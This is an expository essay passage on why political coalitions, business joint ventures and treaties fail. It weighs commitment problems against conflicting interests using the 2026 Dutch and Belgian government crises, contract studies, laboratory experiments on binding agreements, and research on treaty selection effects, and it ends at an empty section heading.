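In November 2026, a dispute over tax nearly brought down the Dutch government of Rob Jetten. Jetten's centrist party D66 governed with the Christian Democrats and the right-wing VVD, but the three held only 66 of the 150 seats in the lower house, so they needed at least ten more votes to pass a budget. On 11 November, D66 and the Christian Democrats agreed with two centre-left opposition parties on a plan to raise taxes on the wealthy and cut them for people on low incomes.

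The VVD, a party in the Dutch coalition, objected to a tax plan for two reasons, according to ABC News' *Dutch coalition near collapse as 1 party is upset over tax* (2026). Its leader, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, called the plan "a poor proposal", which is a disagreement about policy. She also accused the coalition partners of bad faith, saying that they had ambushed her party and that the plan went against the coalition agreement. The VVD's members of parliament voted against the plan.

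The government survived. After four days of talks, the three parties announced a "restoration of trust" (Gore-Langton 2026, *Jetten cabinet survives crisis as coalition agrees to carry on*). Jetten admitted he had been too optimistic about finding broad support. The VVD's ministers agreed to defend the tax plan that their own MPs had opposed (Gore-Langton 2026, *Jetten admits mistakes as VVD ministers back tax plan*).

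Talks about trust would not have kept the VVD in the coalition if the party had found the tax plan itself intolerable. Its ministers' decision to stay suggests that it preferred the coalition, even with this plan, to leaving. That fits a commitment problem, in which the VVD mainly needed assurance that its partners would not go behind its back again. It fits the Lupia and Strøm model equally well, because the VVD may have expected to do badly in an election.

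A binding coalition agreement might not have prevented the crisis either. If it had clearly ruled out the tax plan, D66 and the Christian Democrats could not have made that deal with the centre-left, and the government would have had to find the votes it lacked elsewhere or go without a budget.

A budget crisis in neighbouring Belgium in the same month looks more like a pure bargaining failure. Bart De Wever's five-party government missed budget deadlines on 13 October and 1 November. He offered the king his resignation on 6 November, but the king refused it and sent the parties back to negotiate. According to The Brussels Times' *No budget deal, no government* (2026), De Wever said on 23 November that one partner did not accept the balance of the proposal and that the government could not continue without a budget by the end of the year. A week later the parties still had no deal, and The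 Brussels Times' *Vooruit or back to the start* (2026) reported that one of them, Vooruit, might leave.

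## Why do business alliances and joint ventures fail despite contracts?

Firms can usually sue a partner that breaks their agreement, unlike parties in a political coalition. If coalitions failed mainly because their agreements can't be enforced, partnerships between firms should do well. Yet management researchers often repeat that about half of these partnerships fail.

In a joint venture, two or more firms pool some of their resources in a company they own together. Other alliances are looser, such as agreements to run a shipping service or develop a product. In both, the partners remain separate firms with their own goals, and many still compete with each other.

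### Where the figure of one half comes from

By some accounts, up to 50 percent of alliances fail (Gulati, Sytch and Mehrotra, 2008). Park and Ungson's *Interfirm Rivalry and Managerial Complexity* (2001) puts the share at more than half, and *Strategic Development After the Dissolution of an Alliance* cites a finding that about seven in ten are unsuccessful. But three early studies summarised in Roy Chowdhury and Roy Chowdhury's *Joint venture instability* (2001) each counted something different.

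| Study | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing (1982) | 37 international joint ventures | Unsatisfactory performance | 36% |
| Kogut (1989) | 92 joint ventures in the United States | Ventures that had ended by the sixth year | About half |
| McKinsey | More than 200 alliances worldwide | Endings in which one partner sold its share to the other | Over 80% |

Kogut's result is the closest match to the popular figure, but it includes all ventures that ended, whether or not they failed. If the rate was constant, about 11 percent of the surviving ventures ended each year. That is a lower rate than for new firms in American industries, most of which left their industry within five years.

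Most of the endings in McKinsey's survey were sales, and firms do not usually pay for a worthless business. Kogut, in Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, sees a sale mainly as a sign that one owner values the venture more than the other. Closing the venture is more likely to mean that the business failed or the partners fell out. *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes* examined 355 Japanese stakes in American manufacturers. The Japanese parents gave up stakes in joint ventures more often than stakes in companies they owned outright, but only because they sold them more often. Many joint venture contracts let the partners sell to each other at set intervals, so some of these sales may have followed a procedure agreed at the start.

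However, *Intended and unintended termination of international joint ventures* (Makino, Chan and colleagues, 2007) found that only about 10 percent of endings came after a venture had achieved its original purpose. The other 90 percent followed events the partners had not anticipated. If this figure and McKinsey's applied to the same ventures, at least 70 percent of endings would be sales prompted by unexpected events.

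Distrust can also lead to the sale of a joint venture. Konara, Stone and Mohr argue in *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures* that a firm is more likely to buy a venture, and less likely to sell it, when its partner poses a greater risk. The record would then show the sale but not the commitment problem that caused it.

### A contract that plans for the end

A contract can work as intended even when the partnership it governs ends. One of Kogut's examples is a power industry venture between the engineering group Asea Brown Boveri (ABB) and the American company Westinghouse. The contract gave ABB an option to buy the venture and Westinghouse an option to sell. Kogut thought Westinghouse was probably leaving the business, and that it either could not yet commit to leaving or was helping ABB until ABB could run the American operations alone.

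Suppose, with invented figures, that ABB has the right to buy Westinghouse's share for 50 and Westinghouse has the right to make ABB buy it for 40. If the business grows until the share is worth 70 to ABB and 45 to Westinghouse, ABB buys and both gain. If the business shrinks until the share is worth 30 to either company, Westinghouse sells for 40, though ABB would rather refuse. Westinghouse needs an enforceable contract in that case, but the contract secures a price for leaving and does not keep the partners together.

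Partners' aims can also diverge because one learns from the other. Roy Chowdhury and Roy Chowdhury note that foreign firms often take an Indian partner for its knowledge of local conditions, but this knowledge becomes less valuable to the foreign firm as it learns about those conditions itself. The computer company Unisys, for example, set up its own subsidiary in India and sold its 40 percent holding in a joint venture to its partner, Tata Sons.

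Suppose such a venture earns 100 a year, which the partners share equally. At first the foreign firm could earn 40 alone and the local firm 20, so both gain from the venture. Some years later the foreign firm could earn 90 alone and the local firm still 20. The two would now earn 110 apart, 10 more than they earn together. A contract that forbade them to separate would waste that 10. They would do better with a contract that let the foreign firm leave if it paid its partner between 30 and 40 a year. Partners who foresaw this would choose the second contract, so the break-up belongs in neither count.

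### Rivalry, better partners and management trouble

Researchers in this field call cheating and deception by a partner opportunism, and most treat it as one of several causes of failure. Park and Ungson name two main sources of failure, rivalry between the partners and the complexity of managing an alliance. A binding contract could reduce the danger of opportunism, which they link to failure, but it would not make two organisations easier to coordinate. Das and Teng, in *Instabilities of Strategic Alliances* (2000), attribute instability to tensions between conflicting forces inside the alliance. They count an ending as instability if even one partner had not planned it, so a buyout that only the buyer expected would qualify. Both papers are theoretical and present no data, so they cannot show which cause is most common.

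*Built to Last but Falling Apart* (Greve, Baum and colleagues, 2010) examined why firms withdrew from container shipping alliances worldwide between 1991 and 2004, using a model of the forces that hold partners together and those that cause friction. *Greener Pastures* (Greve, Mitsuhashi and Baum, 2013) found that firms in the same industry were more likely to withdraw when more potential partners would have suited them better than their current ones, even after the researchers controlled for tensions inside the alliance.

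This is better evidence that outside options lead members to leave than the link between states' new alliances and the end of their old ones, because a shipping line's unhappiness does not create a supply of suitable partners. But the result does not show what share of withdrawals happened because better partners were available. A firm that leaves for a better partner has new interests, so its departure belongs at most in the broad count.

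Among the 92 joint ventures Kogut studied, partners that had other business agreements with each other were less likely to dissolve the venture. Kogut attributes this to the damage a break-up would do to those agreements. If so, the risk of that damage helped hold the partners to the venture without a court. But firms with several agreements may also have more interests in common.

Some quarrels combine opportunism and conflicting interests. Suppose a parent company owns half of a joint venture and charges it 14 for a component worth 10. The parent gains 4 as a supplier and loses 2 as an owner, while its partner loses 2. The parent has cheated if the contract sets the price at 10, but if the contract requires only a "fair price", the partners have a dispute over terms.

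### Why firms leave gaps in their contracts

Partners sometimes leave contract terms vague on purpose. According to *Contract Specificity and Its Performance Implications* (Mooi and Ghosh, 2021), open terms let both sides make useful changes later, but they also make it easier for one partner to reopen the deal to exploit the other. Detailed clauses discourage this and clarify each side's duties.

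Contracts leave other gaps because a court could not check whether a partner had kept its promise. In Roy Chowdhury and Roy Chowdhury's model of joint research, only the firm knows the quality of the scientists it assigns to a project. Each firm *i* chooses an effort *e*ᵢ, which costs it *e*ᵢ²/2. The project succeeds with probability *e*₁ + *e*₂ (up to 1), and success is worth *R* to each firm. A firm that considers only its own profit chooses effort *R*. If both firms could bind themselves, each would choose 2*R*, because its effort also benefits its partner.

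If money is measured in units of €100 million and *R* is 0.2, success is worth €20 million to each firm. Without binding promises, each firm spends €2 million, the project has a 40 percent chance of success, and each firm expects a profit of €6 million. With binding promises, each would spend €8 million, the chance of success would rise to 80 percent, and each would expect a profit of €8 million.

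The venture in this example survives because each firm would expect only about €4.1 million from competing to develop the product. As with price wars in cartels, the commitment problem wastes money without causing a recorded failure. But if success is worth less than about €7.7 million to each firm, working together without binding promises is less profitable than competing, so the firms never form the venture, even though one with binding promises would be better for both.

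### What happens when partners go to law

Litigation is a slow and costly way to enforce a promise. Lumineau and Quélin (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Interorganizational Opportunism and Contracting Mechanisms*, studied 102 buyer-supplier disputes that one law firm handled between 1991 and 2005, each with a file of 800 to 5,000 pages. About 60 percent ended in litigation, and the parties settled the rest privately. The most common issue, in 40 percent of the disputes, was the scope of the deal and what the supplier had to deliver. The other disputes were about quality, delays and payment.

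Of the 102 disputes, 50 began with a complaint that a partner had broken a written term, and 52 with a complaint that a partner had violated the spirit of the agreement. Legal fees were typically more than twice as high when the dispute began over a written term. Lumineau and Quélin suggest that firms spend more on lawyers when a court can verify the breach. If so, courts help least with violations of an agreement's spirit, which started about half of these disputes.

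The count of complaints probably overstates cheating, because it relies on the firms' accusations against each other. In one case, a small French machinery firm hired an Austrian company in 2003 to make specialised components. Their contract set out weekly coordination in detail but had no clauses on monitoring or penalties. After a few months, the French firm began to doubt that its supplier could develop the parts as promised. The dispute went on for nine months after the lawyers came in, and the French firm paid €21,180 in legal fees before the two sides settled. Lumineau and Quélin classify this as opportunism, but if the supplier was unable to make the parts, no enforcement could have produced them.

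Contracts with more clauses on control and coordination were associated with lower fees and fewer complaints about broken written terms. Lumineau and Quélin warn that the clauses may not be the cause, since firms may write their contracts with the likely disputes in mind. In *Shadow of the contract* (2011), Lumineau and Malhotra found that a contract's level of detail affects how firms try to resolve a dispute, and that some approaches cost more than others.

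### Do detailed contracts and trust help?

Several meta-analyses find that contracts are useful but have limits. *Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015) combined 149 studies of 33,051 relationships between organisations and found that contracts, trust and shared norms jointly reduce opportunism and improve performance. Relationships with stronger contracts also tended to have more trust, which is evidence against the idea that one simply replaces the other.

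Having a detailed contract and invoking it seem to have opposite effects. *Effectiveness of Contracts in Marketing Exchange Relationships* (2020) found that having a detailed contract was associated with less opportunism, but using the contract to settle disputes and enforce obligations was associated with more. Invoking a contract may antagonise a partner, or firms may turn to the contract because the partner is already cheating. *Channel relationships and opportunism*, by Miller, Munoz and Mallin, surveyed 145 American distributors and found that enforcing contracts did not by itself have a significant effect on opportunism.

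The value of a contract also depends on what the partners are unsure about. *The effectiveness of contractual and trust-based governance in strategic alliances* (Krishnan, Geyskens and Steenkamp, 2016) combined 82 samples covering more than 15,000 alliances. Extensive contracts worked best when partners had little or moderate reason to fear that the other was hiding or distorting information, and when outside conditions were hard to predict. They harmed performance when both kinds of uncertainty were high or both were low. This is probably because the burden of a long contract outweighs its protection in a calm, open relationship, while in a very uncertain one the contract can't cover enough of what might happen.

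Trust is strongly associated with performance. *Calculative trust, relational trust, and organizational performance*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, distinguishes calculative trust, which rests on calculating that the partner would lose by cheating, from relational trust, which builds through experience. Calculative trust had a correlation of 0.46 with performance and relational trust had one of 0.49, so each statistically accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the variation in performance. The direction of cause is unclear, because partners who do well together have more reason to trust each other.

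The same meta-analysis estimates how calculated trust might improve performance. The effect through sharing more information was 3.3 times as strong as the effect through less uncertainty about conflict and opportunism. This suggests that partners gain more from sharing information than from feeling safer. But firms share information partly because they expect their partner not to misuse it, so a commitment problem could still underlie much of the effect. Another meta-analysis by Connelly and colleagues (2018) found that a reputation for integrity improves the efficiency of relationships more than a reputation for competence does. Whether a partner will keep its word therefore seems to matter even where courts exist.

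Shared goals matter too. *Antecedents of international joint ventures’ past, present and future* (Batra, Gupta and Dhir, 2021) reviewed 97 samples and found that studies broadly agree on how compatible goals, contracts and trust relate to joint venture performance, but their results for conflict, control and commitment vary.

### Do interests dominate once courts exist?

The frequent sales, exit clauses and departures for better partners suggest that many business partnerships end because the partners' interests change. This gives some support to the view that conflicting interests are the main cause of failure once promises are enforceable. However, none of these studies gives the share of endings that opportunism caused. Ordinary contracts also leave much opportunism unpunished, so the evidence cannot show what would happen under a contract that covered every case and cost nothing to enforce.

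The choice of contract also distorts the comparison. According to Kogut, firms form joint ventures partly because an ordinary contract offers too little protection. Each partner puts in money that it would lose if the venture failed, which discourages cheating. Joint ventures may therefore include an unusually large share of partnerships at risk of cheating. But the data omit partnerships that even a joint venture could not protect. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that firms facing high uncertainty of both kinds may do better to bring the work inside a single company.

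Counting the partnerships that never form could reverse the apparent importance of the two causes. Suppose 100 pairs of firms could gain by working together, but 60 pairs never sign because no available contract would protect them. Of the 40 that do sign, eight fail because their aims diverge and two because of cheating. Conflicting interests then explain 80 percent of the recorded failures, even though weak enforcement prevented 60 partnerships.

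Researchers cannot easily correct for this, because firms respond to risk differently. Cao, Li and colleagues (2018) combined 167 articles on relationships in 35 countries and found that the link between the dangers of a deal and the safeguards firms choose depends on national culture. A cleaner test would give similar partners the same deal and randomly choose which could make binding promises.

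## How much do enforceable contracts raise cooperation in experiments?

Researchers can run this kind of test in a laboratory by setting the payoffs, paying subjects according to the results, and letting some groups make binding promises while others play the same game without them. In almost all the experiments below, everyone earns more if all cooperate than if nobody does. The results therefore show how much enforcement helps when a worthwhile deal exists, but not how often one exists.

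### Paying a partner to cooperate

One simple design adds binding payments to a prisoner's dilemma. Before playing, each player names a sum they will pay the other for cooperating, much as Wyse and colleagues' language-model agents could pledge part of their score. The experimenter enforces the payments, but both players can still defect.

In Andreoni and Varian's 1999 game, the two players earn 6 and 7 if both cooperate, and 3 and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 (the first player) or 11 (the second), and the other gets nothing. If the first player promises to pay the second 5 for cooperating, and the second promises to pay the first 4, each earns 1 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Allowing such payments raised the cooperation rate from 26 to 50 percent in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005).

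Charness and colleagues ran their own test with 144 subjects, each of whom played one of three prisoner's dilemmas 25 times with changing partners. In each game, 32 subjects could promise payments and 16 could not. The option to promise payments raised cooperation from 16 to 54 percent in one game, from 18 to 68 percent in another, and from 11 to 43 percent in the third.

Cooperation did not rise further partly because subjects often promised too little. About a third of the pairs of promises left at least one player with a reason to cheat on a cooperating partner. Larger promises still left a problem of trust. In one game, the first player earns 40 and the second 52 if both cooperate, and they earn 28 and 24 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 52 (the first player) or 60 (the second), and the other gets 8. Suppose the first promises to pay the second 12 for cooperating,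 and the second promises the first 16. Mutual cooperation then pays them 44 and 48, while cheating on a cooperating partner pays only 40 for the first and 44 for the second. But if the first player expects the second to defect, defecting pays 28 and cooperating only 24, so the payments have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

Even when the promises were in the range that can in theory sustain cooperation, both players cooperated only 54, 60 and 29 percent of the time in the three games. Cooperation also seems to have depended on the terms. In the game just described, both players cooperated in 77 percent of cases when the two promises were equal, but in 40 percent when the payments widened the gap between their earnings. Each of these two figures comes from only about 20 cases, but the other two games show the same pattern. A contract binding both players to cooperate would have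 removed the problem of trust, if both agreed to sign it.

### Groups that refuse to be bound

Other experiments let groups bind themselves to cooperate, usually in a public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common project. Each contributed token returns more than one token to the group in total but less than one to the contributor. Each player therefore earns more by contributing nothing, even though everyone gains if all contribute.

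In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) studied 164 subjects in groups of four. Each group played 20 rounds together, and each player received 20 tokens a round. In about half the groups, players could first volunteer for an organisation that bound its members to contribute all their tokens. The organisation took effect only if every volunteer then approved it, and players who had not volunteered could still contribute nothing.

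When each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every player, letting groups form an organisation raised the average contribution from 5.0 to 10.6 tokens. When each token returned 0.65, the average rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, an increase that could be due to chance. Groups formed an organisation in 43 percent of rounds at the lower return and about 60 percent at the higher one.

Many groups rejected the organisation because someone had stayed out. Suppose three of the four players bind themselves at the lower return. Each gets 24 tokens from the project and pays a third of the organisation's running cost of 2, which leaves about 23.3, more than the 20 each would have if nobody contributed. But the player who stayed out keeps 20 tokens and also gets 24 from the project, or 44 in total. Groups with three volunteers rejected the organisation 77 percent of the time. When all four volunteered,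 they rejected it 31 percent of the time, and only 14 percent in the second half of the experiment.

Large groups find it much harder to bind themselves. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, ran a similar experiment with 308 students. Groups of four created a binding organisation in 39 percent of rounds, groups of eight in 15 percent, and groups of 12 in 11 percent. They kept the profit from a given level of participation the same across group sizes, so the larger groups did not have less to gain.

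In groups of every size, about a fifth of the subjects always voted against an organisation that included most players but left some out. If a fifth of people object, the chance that no volunteer is an objector is about 50 percent with three volunteers and 9 percent with 11. The objectors almost always voted yes when everyone had volunteered, so they seem to have disliked free riders more than being bound. But full participation became rare as groups grew, falling from 37 percent of attempts in groups of four to 2 percent in groups of 12.

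Other studies also find that groups often fail to make full use of binding agreements. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that few players join a coalition that requires members to contribute whatever is best for the coalition as a whole. *Do binding agreements solve the social dilemma?* finds that when agreements form one after another, a small coalition may free-ride on a larger one. Dannenberg and Gallier's survey of 20 years of experiments, *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (2019), concludes that almost all institutions improve cooperation if players adopt them, but that players do not always adopt them.

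### When some players gain more than others

The players in Kosfeld and colleagues' groups all had the same payoffs, so they had little reason to argue about who should contribute how much. In *Institution Formation and Cooperation with Heterogeneous Agents*, Kube, Schaube and colleagues (2014) made the payoffs unequal in some groups. They divided 282 subjects into groups of three that stayed together for 20 rounds, and gave each player 20 tokens per round. In some groups, each contributed token returned two thirds of a token to every player. In others, it returned three quarters of a token to two of the players and half a token to the third. A contributed token was worth two tokens to the group in both cases, so the total gain from cooperation was the same.

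Some groups could vote on a rule binding all three players to contribute everything. It took effect only if all three agreed, so nobody could stay out and free-ride, and enforcement was free. Groups adopted the rule in 87 percent of rounds when players had equal gains, but in only 56 percent when gains were unequal. Most of the opposition came from the players who gained least. They voted yes 60 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the others.

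The rule would have made all of them richer. In groups that had no rule to vote on, the low-gain player earned about 27 tokens a round and the others about 29. Under the rule, the low-gain player earned 30 and the others earned 45.

Being able to vote for an enforced rule recovered 52 percent of the surplus that unequal players lost without one. Each contributed token adds one token to the group's total earnings, so the average contribution divided by 20 is the share of the possible surplus that the group achieves. Without a rule, unequal players contributed 8.05 tokens on average and so lost 11.95 of every 20. When they could vote on the rule, they contributed 14.21, which recovered 6.16 of the 11.95 tokens.

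Kube and colleagues also tested a rule that required two players to contribute 20 tokens each and the third to contribute 8. In unequal groups, the low-gain player had to contribute 8.

| Gains and duties | Rounds in which groups adopted the rule | Average contribution without a vote | Average contribution with a vote | Lost surplus recovered | Still lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains, equal duties | 87% | 10.72 | 18.18 | 80% | 20% |
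| Equal gains, unequal duties | 27% | 10.72 | 11.44 | 8% | 92% |
| Unequal gains, equal duties | 56% | 8.05 | 14.21 | 52% | 48% |
| Unequal gains, unequal duties | 77% | 8.05 | 13.85 | 49% | 51% |

These percentages are approximate because each average comes from only 15 or 16 groups. They also depend on the rules for joining. The same calculation for Kosfeld and colleagues' groups, in which players could stay out, gives only 35 percent at the lower return and 21 percent at the higher one.

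Once a group had adopted the rule of equal duties, nobody could cheat and every player contributed 20. The 48 percent that remained lost therefore comes entirely from rounds in which someone voted no. Some of those votes may have been due to inexperience, since players with equal gains and equal duties still lost 20 percent, mostly in the early rounds, even though they had no terms to dispute. If unequal players lost as much through inexperience, disputes over terms account for about 29 percent of the original loss. If they lost nothing through inexperience, disputes account for the full 48 percent. The gap in support for the rule between equal and unequal groups persisted over the 20 rounds, which suggests that inexperience does not fully explain the disputes.

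A fairer rule made agreement easier but recovered no more of the surplus. When the low-gain player had to contribute only 8 tokens, all three players earned 36, and low-gain players voted yes 94 percent of the time. But the rule required only 48 of the 60 tokens that the group could have contributed. It recovered 49 percent of the original loss. Another 33 percent remained because of the lower required contribution, and the last 18 percent because some groups failed to adopt the rule.

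Side payments could have done better than either rule. If everyone contributed 20 tokens and each high-gain player gave 5 to the low-gain player, all three would earn 40. But Kube and colleagues did not allow side payments, and each group could only accept or reject one rule. Players who could negotiate a contract might have lost less than 48 percent, although they might have held out for better terms.

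Some evidence suggests that players can agree on unequal terms themselves. Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2017), in *Climate Negotiations in the Lab*, let groups vote on how much each member should contribute to a common target. The votes had to be unanimous but were not binding. Groups often agreed on the best total contribution and mostly kept their agreements, even when contributing cost some members more than others. They tended to equalise the members' costs, although this reduced the group's total payoff. But groups that failed to agree did worse than groups that had no vote at all.

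### Is a vote against the rule a conflict of interest?

Voting no was a mistake for low-gain players who cared only about money, because they would have earned more under the rule than they usually did without it. No other rule was on offer, so they could not have been holding out for a better one. Kube and colleagues argue that many people dislike earning less than others and will give up money to avoid it.

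This is plausible because low-gain players gave up little by voting no. The rule gave each of them about 3 more tokens than playing without it, but left them 15 tokens behind the others instead of 2. A player who minded each token of that gap as much as losing a quarter of a token would have been about equally happy with or without the rule. Anyone who minded the gap more would have preferred no rule, so their refusal would reflect a conflict of interest over the only deal available.

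A questionnaire gives this explanation some support. Kube and colleagues asked subjects for the smallest share of a hypothetical €10 they would accept from someone else. Low-gain players who demanded more were slightly less likely to vote for equal duties (a correlation of −0.11). Players with equal gains also disliked unequal terms. When a rule required only 8 tokens from one of them, even that player voted no 32 percent of the time.

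### Testing the theories of war

The experiments above compare enforcement with its absence. Quek compared commitment problems with private information by having subjects bargain in a simulated crisis that could end in war. The commitment problem significantly increased conflict, while private information had no significant effect. All three kinds of enforcement that Quek tested reduced conflict, whether the enforcement came from outside, from the players themselves, or as an unintended by-product.

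Quek's result on private information may depend on the experiment's payoffs. In Jackson and Morelli's example, hidden strength leads to war only if war costs each side less than an eighth of the prize. An experiment with a higher cost of war would find no effect of private information even if the theory were correct. Quek's results therefore support the claim that enforcement can prevent conflict more strongly than the claim that private information seldom causes it.

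In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested whether a longer expected future makes a shift in power more dangerous. Seventy-two subjects played in pairs. In each period, player A offered player B a share of a resource worth 1. If B refused, each lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for as long as the pair continued. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30 percent in the first period and 70 percent after that. The chance of reaching another period was 30 percent for half the subjects and 70 percent for the rest.

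At a 70 percent chance of continuing, owning the resource from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.33 on average. Fighting in the first period is worth 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 2.13 to B. If B waits, fighting in the second period will be worth only 0.3 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 0.8, and A has no reason to offer more than that. Even if A gave up the whole resource in the first period, waiting would be worth only 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.56 to B, so B should reject any first offer. At a 30 percent chance of continuing, fighting in the first period is worth only 0.8, and B should accept a first offer of about 0.73 or more.

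Once subjects had some experience of the game, they rejected 63 percent of first offers when the expected future was long and 51 percent when it was short. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.08). It is stronger when offers below half are excluded, which changes the rejection rates to 61 and 45 percent, respectively.

A longer future can deter cheating, as it does in cartels. But Tingley's result supports the prediction that a longer future makes agreement harder when power is shifting, because the declining side has more to lose by waiting. Patience also makes agreement harder in Fearon's two-stage model.

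But the commitment problem explains only part of the conflict in Tingley's experiment. In theory, B should have rejected every first offer when the future was long. When it was short, A should have offered enough for B to always accept. The rejection rates in the two cases differed by 12 percentage points. The many rejections when the future was short must have had other causes, such as low offers, mistakes or a dislike of unequal shares. Tingley also did not let A make binding promises about later offers, so the experiment cannot show how many conflicts a contract would have prevented.

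### Small stakes, student subjects and known payoffs

All these experiments involved small sums. Kube and colleagues' subjects earned about €16 on average for 80 minutes. A low-gain player who blocked the rule of equal duties gave up about 3 tokens, or 8 cents, whereas a state or firm would usually lose far more by rejecting a profitable deal as unfair. People may be more willing to accept unequal terms when refusing would lose them more. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, groups with three volunteers rejected the organisation 77 percent of the time at the lower return and 63 percent at the higher one, where they had more to gain from it. But higher stakes also give each party more reason to fight over its share.

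Most of the subjects were students, who may handle these games differently from diplomats or executives. Charness and colleagues recruited students with high grades or a background in mathematics or science to get subjects who could work out suitable payments. In Tingley's experiment, the effect of a longer future was clearer after subjects had practised, so experienced negotiators might behave more as the theory predicts. Tingley notes that students and other participants sought different information in an earlier study of simulated conflicts, but sees no clear reason to expect other people to behave in the opposite way.

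The players also usually knew what everyone would earn. This removed a common obstacle to bargaining, so enforcement may recover less surplus outside the laboratory. However, it let players see how unequal a deal was. If the low-gain players in Kube and colleagues' experiment had not known that the others would earn 45, more of them might have accepted 30.

Enforcement in the laboratory was more reliable than it is for most real contracts, and the rules left no gaps to argue over. Payoffs stayed the same from round to round, except for Tingley's shift in power. A group that adopted a rule was bound by it for one round and could then vote again. These experiments are therefore much closer to the narrow count than to the broad one, which depends on whether parties would bind themselves for years without knowing how their interests might change.

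## What share of failures can be put down to commitment problems?

We can only estimate this share from coalitions that left a record, and those are not a representative sample. The record leaves out partners who distrusted each other too much to sign anything, and most cartels that fell apart within weeks. An alliance that deterred every attacker appears only as an untested treaty. Some of the missing failures came from commitment problems and others from conflicting interests, so the recorded share could be too low or too high.

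### Treaties that are easy to keep

By the mid-1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, had observed that states usually comply with regulatory treaties even though other states rarely punish violations. They blamed most violations on vague wording, governments' limited capacity, and social or economic changes that nobody controlled. If they are right, cheating is a minor cause of failure.

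Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who sees that orchestras make few mistakes whether or not they have lost most of their rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that lost rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states that cannot enforce a demanding treaty may sign an easy one and keep it.

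Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a tariff treaty. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent, and both would gain from cutting them. Each would gain even more by cheating while the other complied, and this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the agreed cut gets deeper. The only deterrent is the threat that the other state will return to high tariffs. A threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to enforce a cut of 5 percent. With a discount factor of 0.95, even a threat of high tariffs forever cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 percent.

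If the two states can threaten only brief retaliation, they will sign a shallow treaty and comply with it. A deeper treaty backed by long punishments would be worth many times as much to them, but a count of violations would not measure what they lose by settling for the shallow one.

Several well-known treaties were shallow in this sense. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at about their existing number, and the second allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts that the Montreal Protocol required in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified it.

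However, states may avoid deeper commitments because they cannot enforce them or because they do not want them. Downs and colleagues admit that their argument fails if incentives to cheat are much rarer than game theorists assume, and that nobody can list the treaties states might have signed. They look instead at whether enforcement became stronger as cooperation deepened, which it did in trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could veto a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which came with deeper cuts in trade barriers, made rulings and retaliation automatic unless all members objected. This fits the argument, but governments might also have accepted stricter rules because they had come to want more trade.

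Arms control may be a counterexample. Later treaties eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40 percent without any enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may have required less change than they appear to, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons no longer existed. If so, the cuts became possible because interests changed.

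Downs and colleagues also argue that selection distorts a list of violations less than a list of treaties. Even if few treaties tempt their members to cheat, those few will produce more than their share of violations. Their main example is the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s. It allowed aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to weigh up to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each weighed nearly 36,000. A Japanese cruiser, the *Atago*, exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The treaty's vague wording might excuse some of Japan's island fortifications, but not the oversized ships. Sorting failures by cause is therefore safer than inferring causes from high compliance, although it still misses the treaties that states never signed.

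### Treaties that select their members

A treaty can also look effective because it attracts states that would have behaved well anyway. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) measures this effect for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current transactions. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for non-signatories.

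Some of this gap existed before countries signed, because the IMF usually urges countries to sign only after they have removed most of their restrictions. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent about four years before signing.

An earlier study by Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between countries and found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein also tried to correct for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. The method estimates the decision to sign and the later behaviour together, and allows the same hidden factors to influence both. With this correction, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect in later years. Von Stein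 attributes between 31 and 95 percent of the usual estimate to selection.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) replied that a treaty can attract states that already intend to comply and still give them a reason not to backslide. Simmons and Hopkins argued that von Stein's statistical method was unreliable and that other changes to the analysis had also lowered the estimate. When they held those other changes constant, correcting for selection reduced the effect by about a quarter, from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second. They also matched signatories with similar non-signatories and found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate. In one matched sample, restrictions barely fell in the four years before signing, from 70.5 to 65.9 percent.

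Both sides therefore agree that there is a selection effect, but they dispute its size. The effect also probably works in the opposite direction from the tariff example. The governments that stayed out of Article VIII seem mostly to have wanted the option of restricting payments, so counting them would add conflicts of interest to the record. In the tariff example, counting the deep treaties that states could not enforce would add commitment problems.

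### Untested alliances and undiscovered cartels

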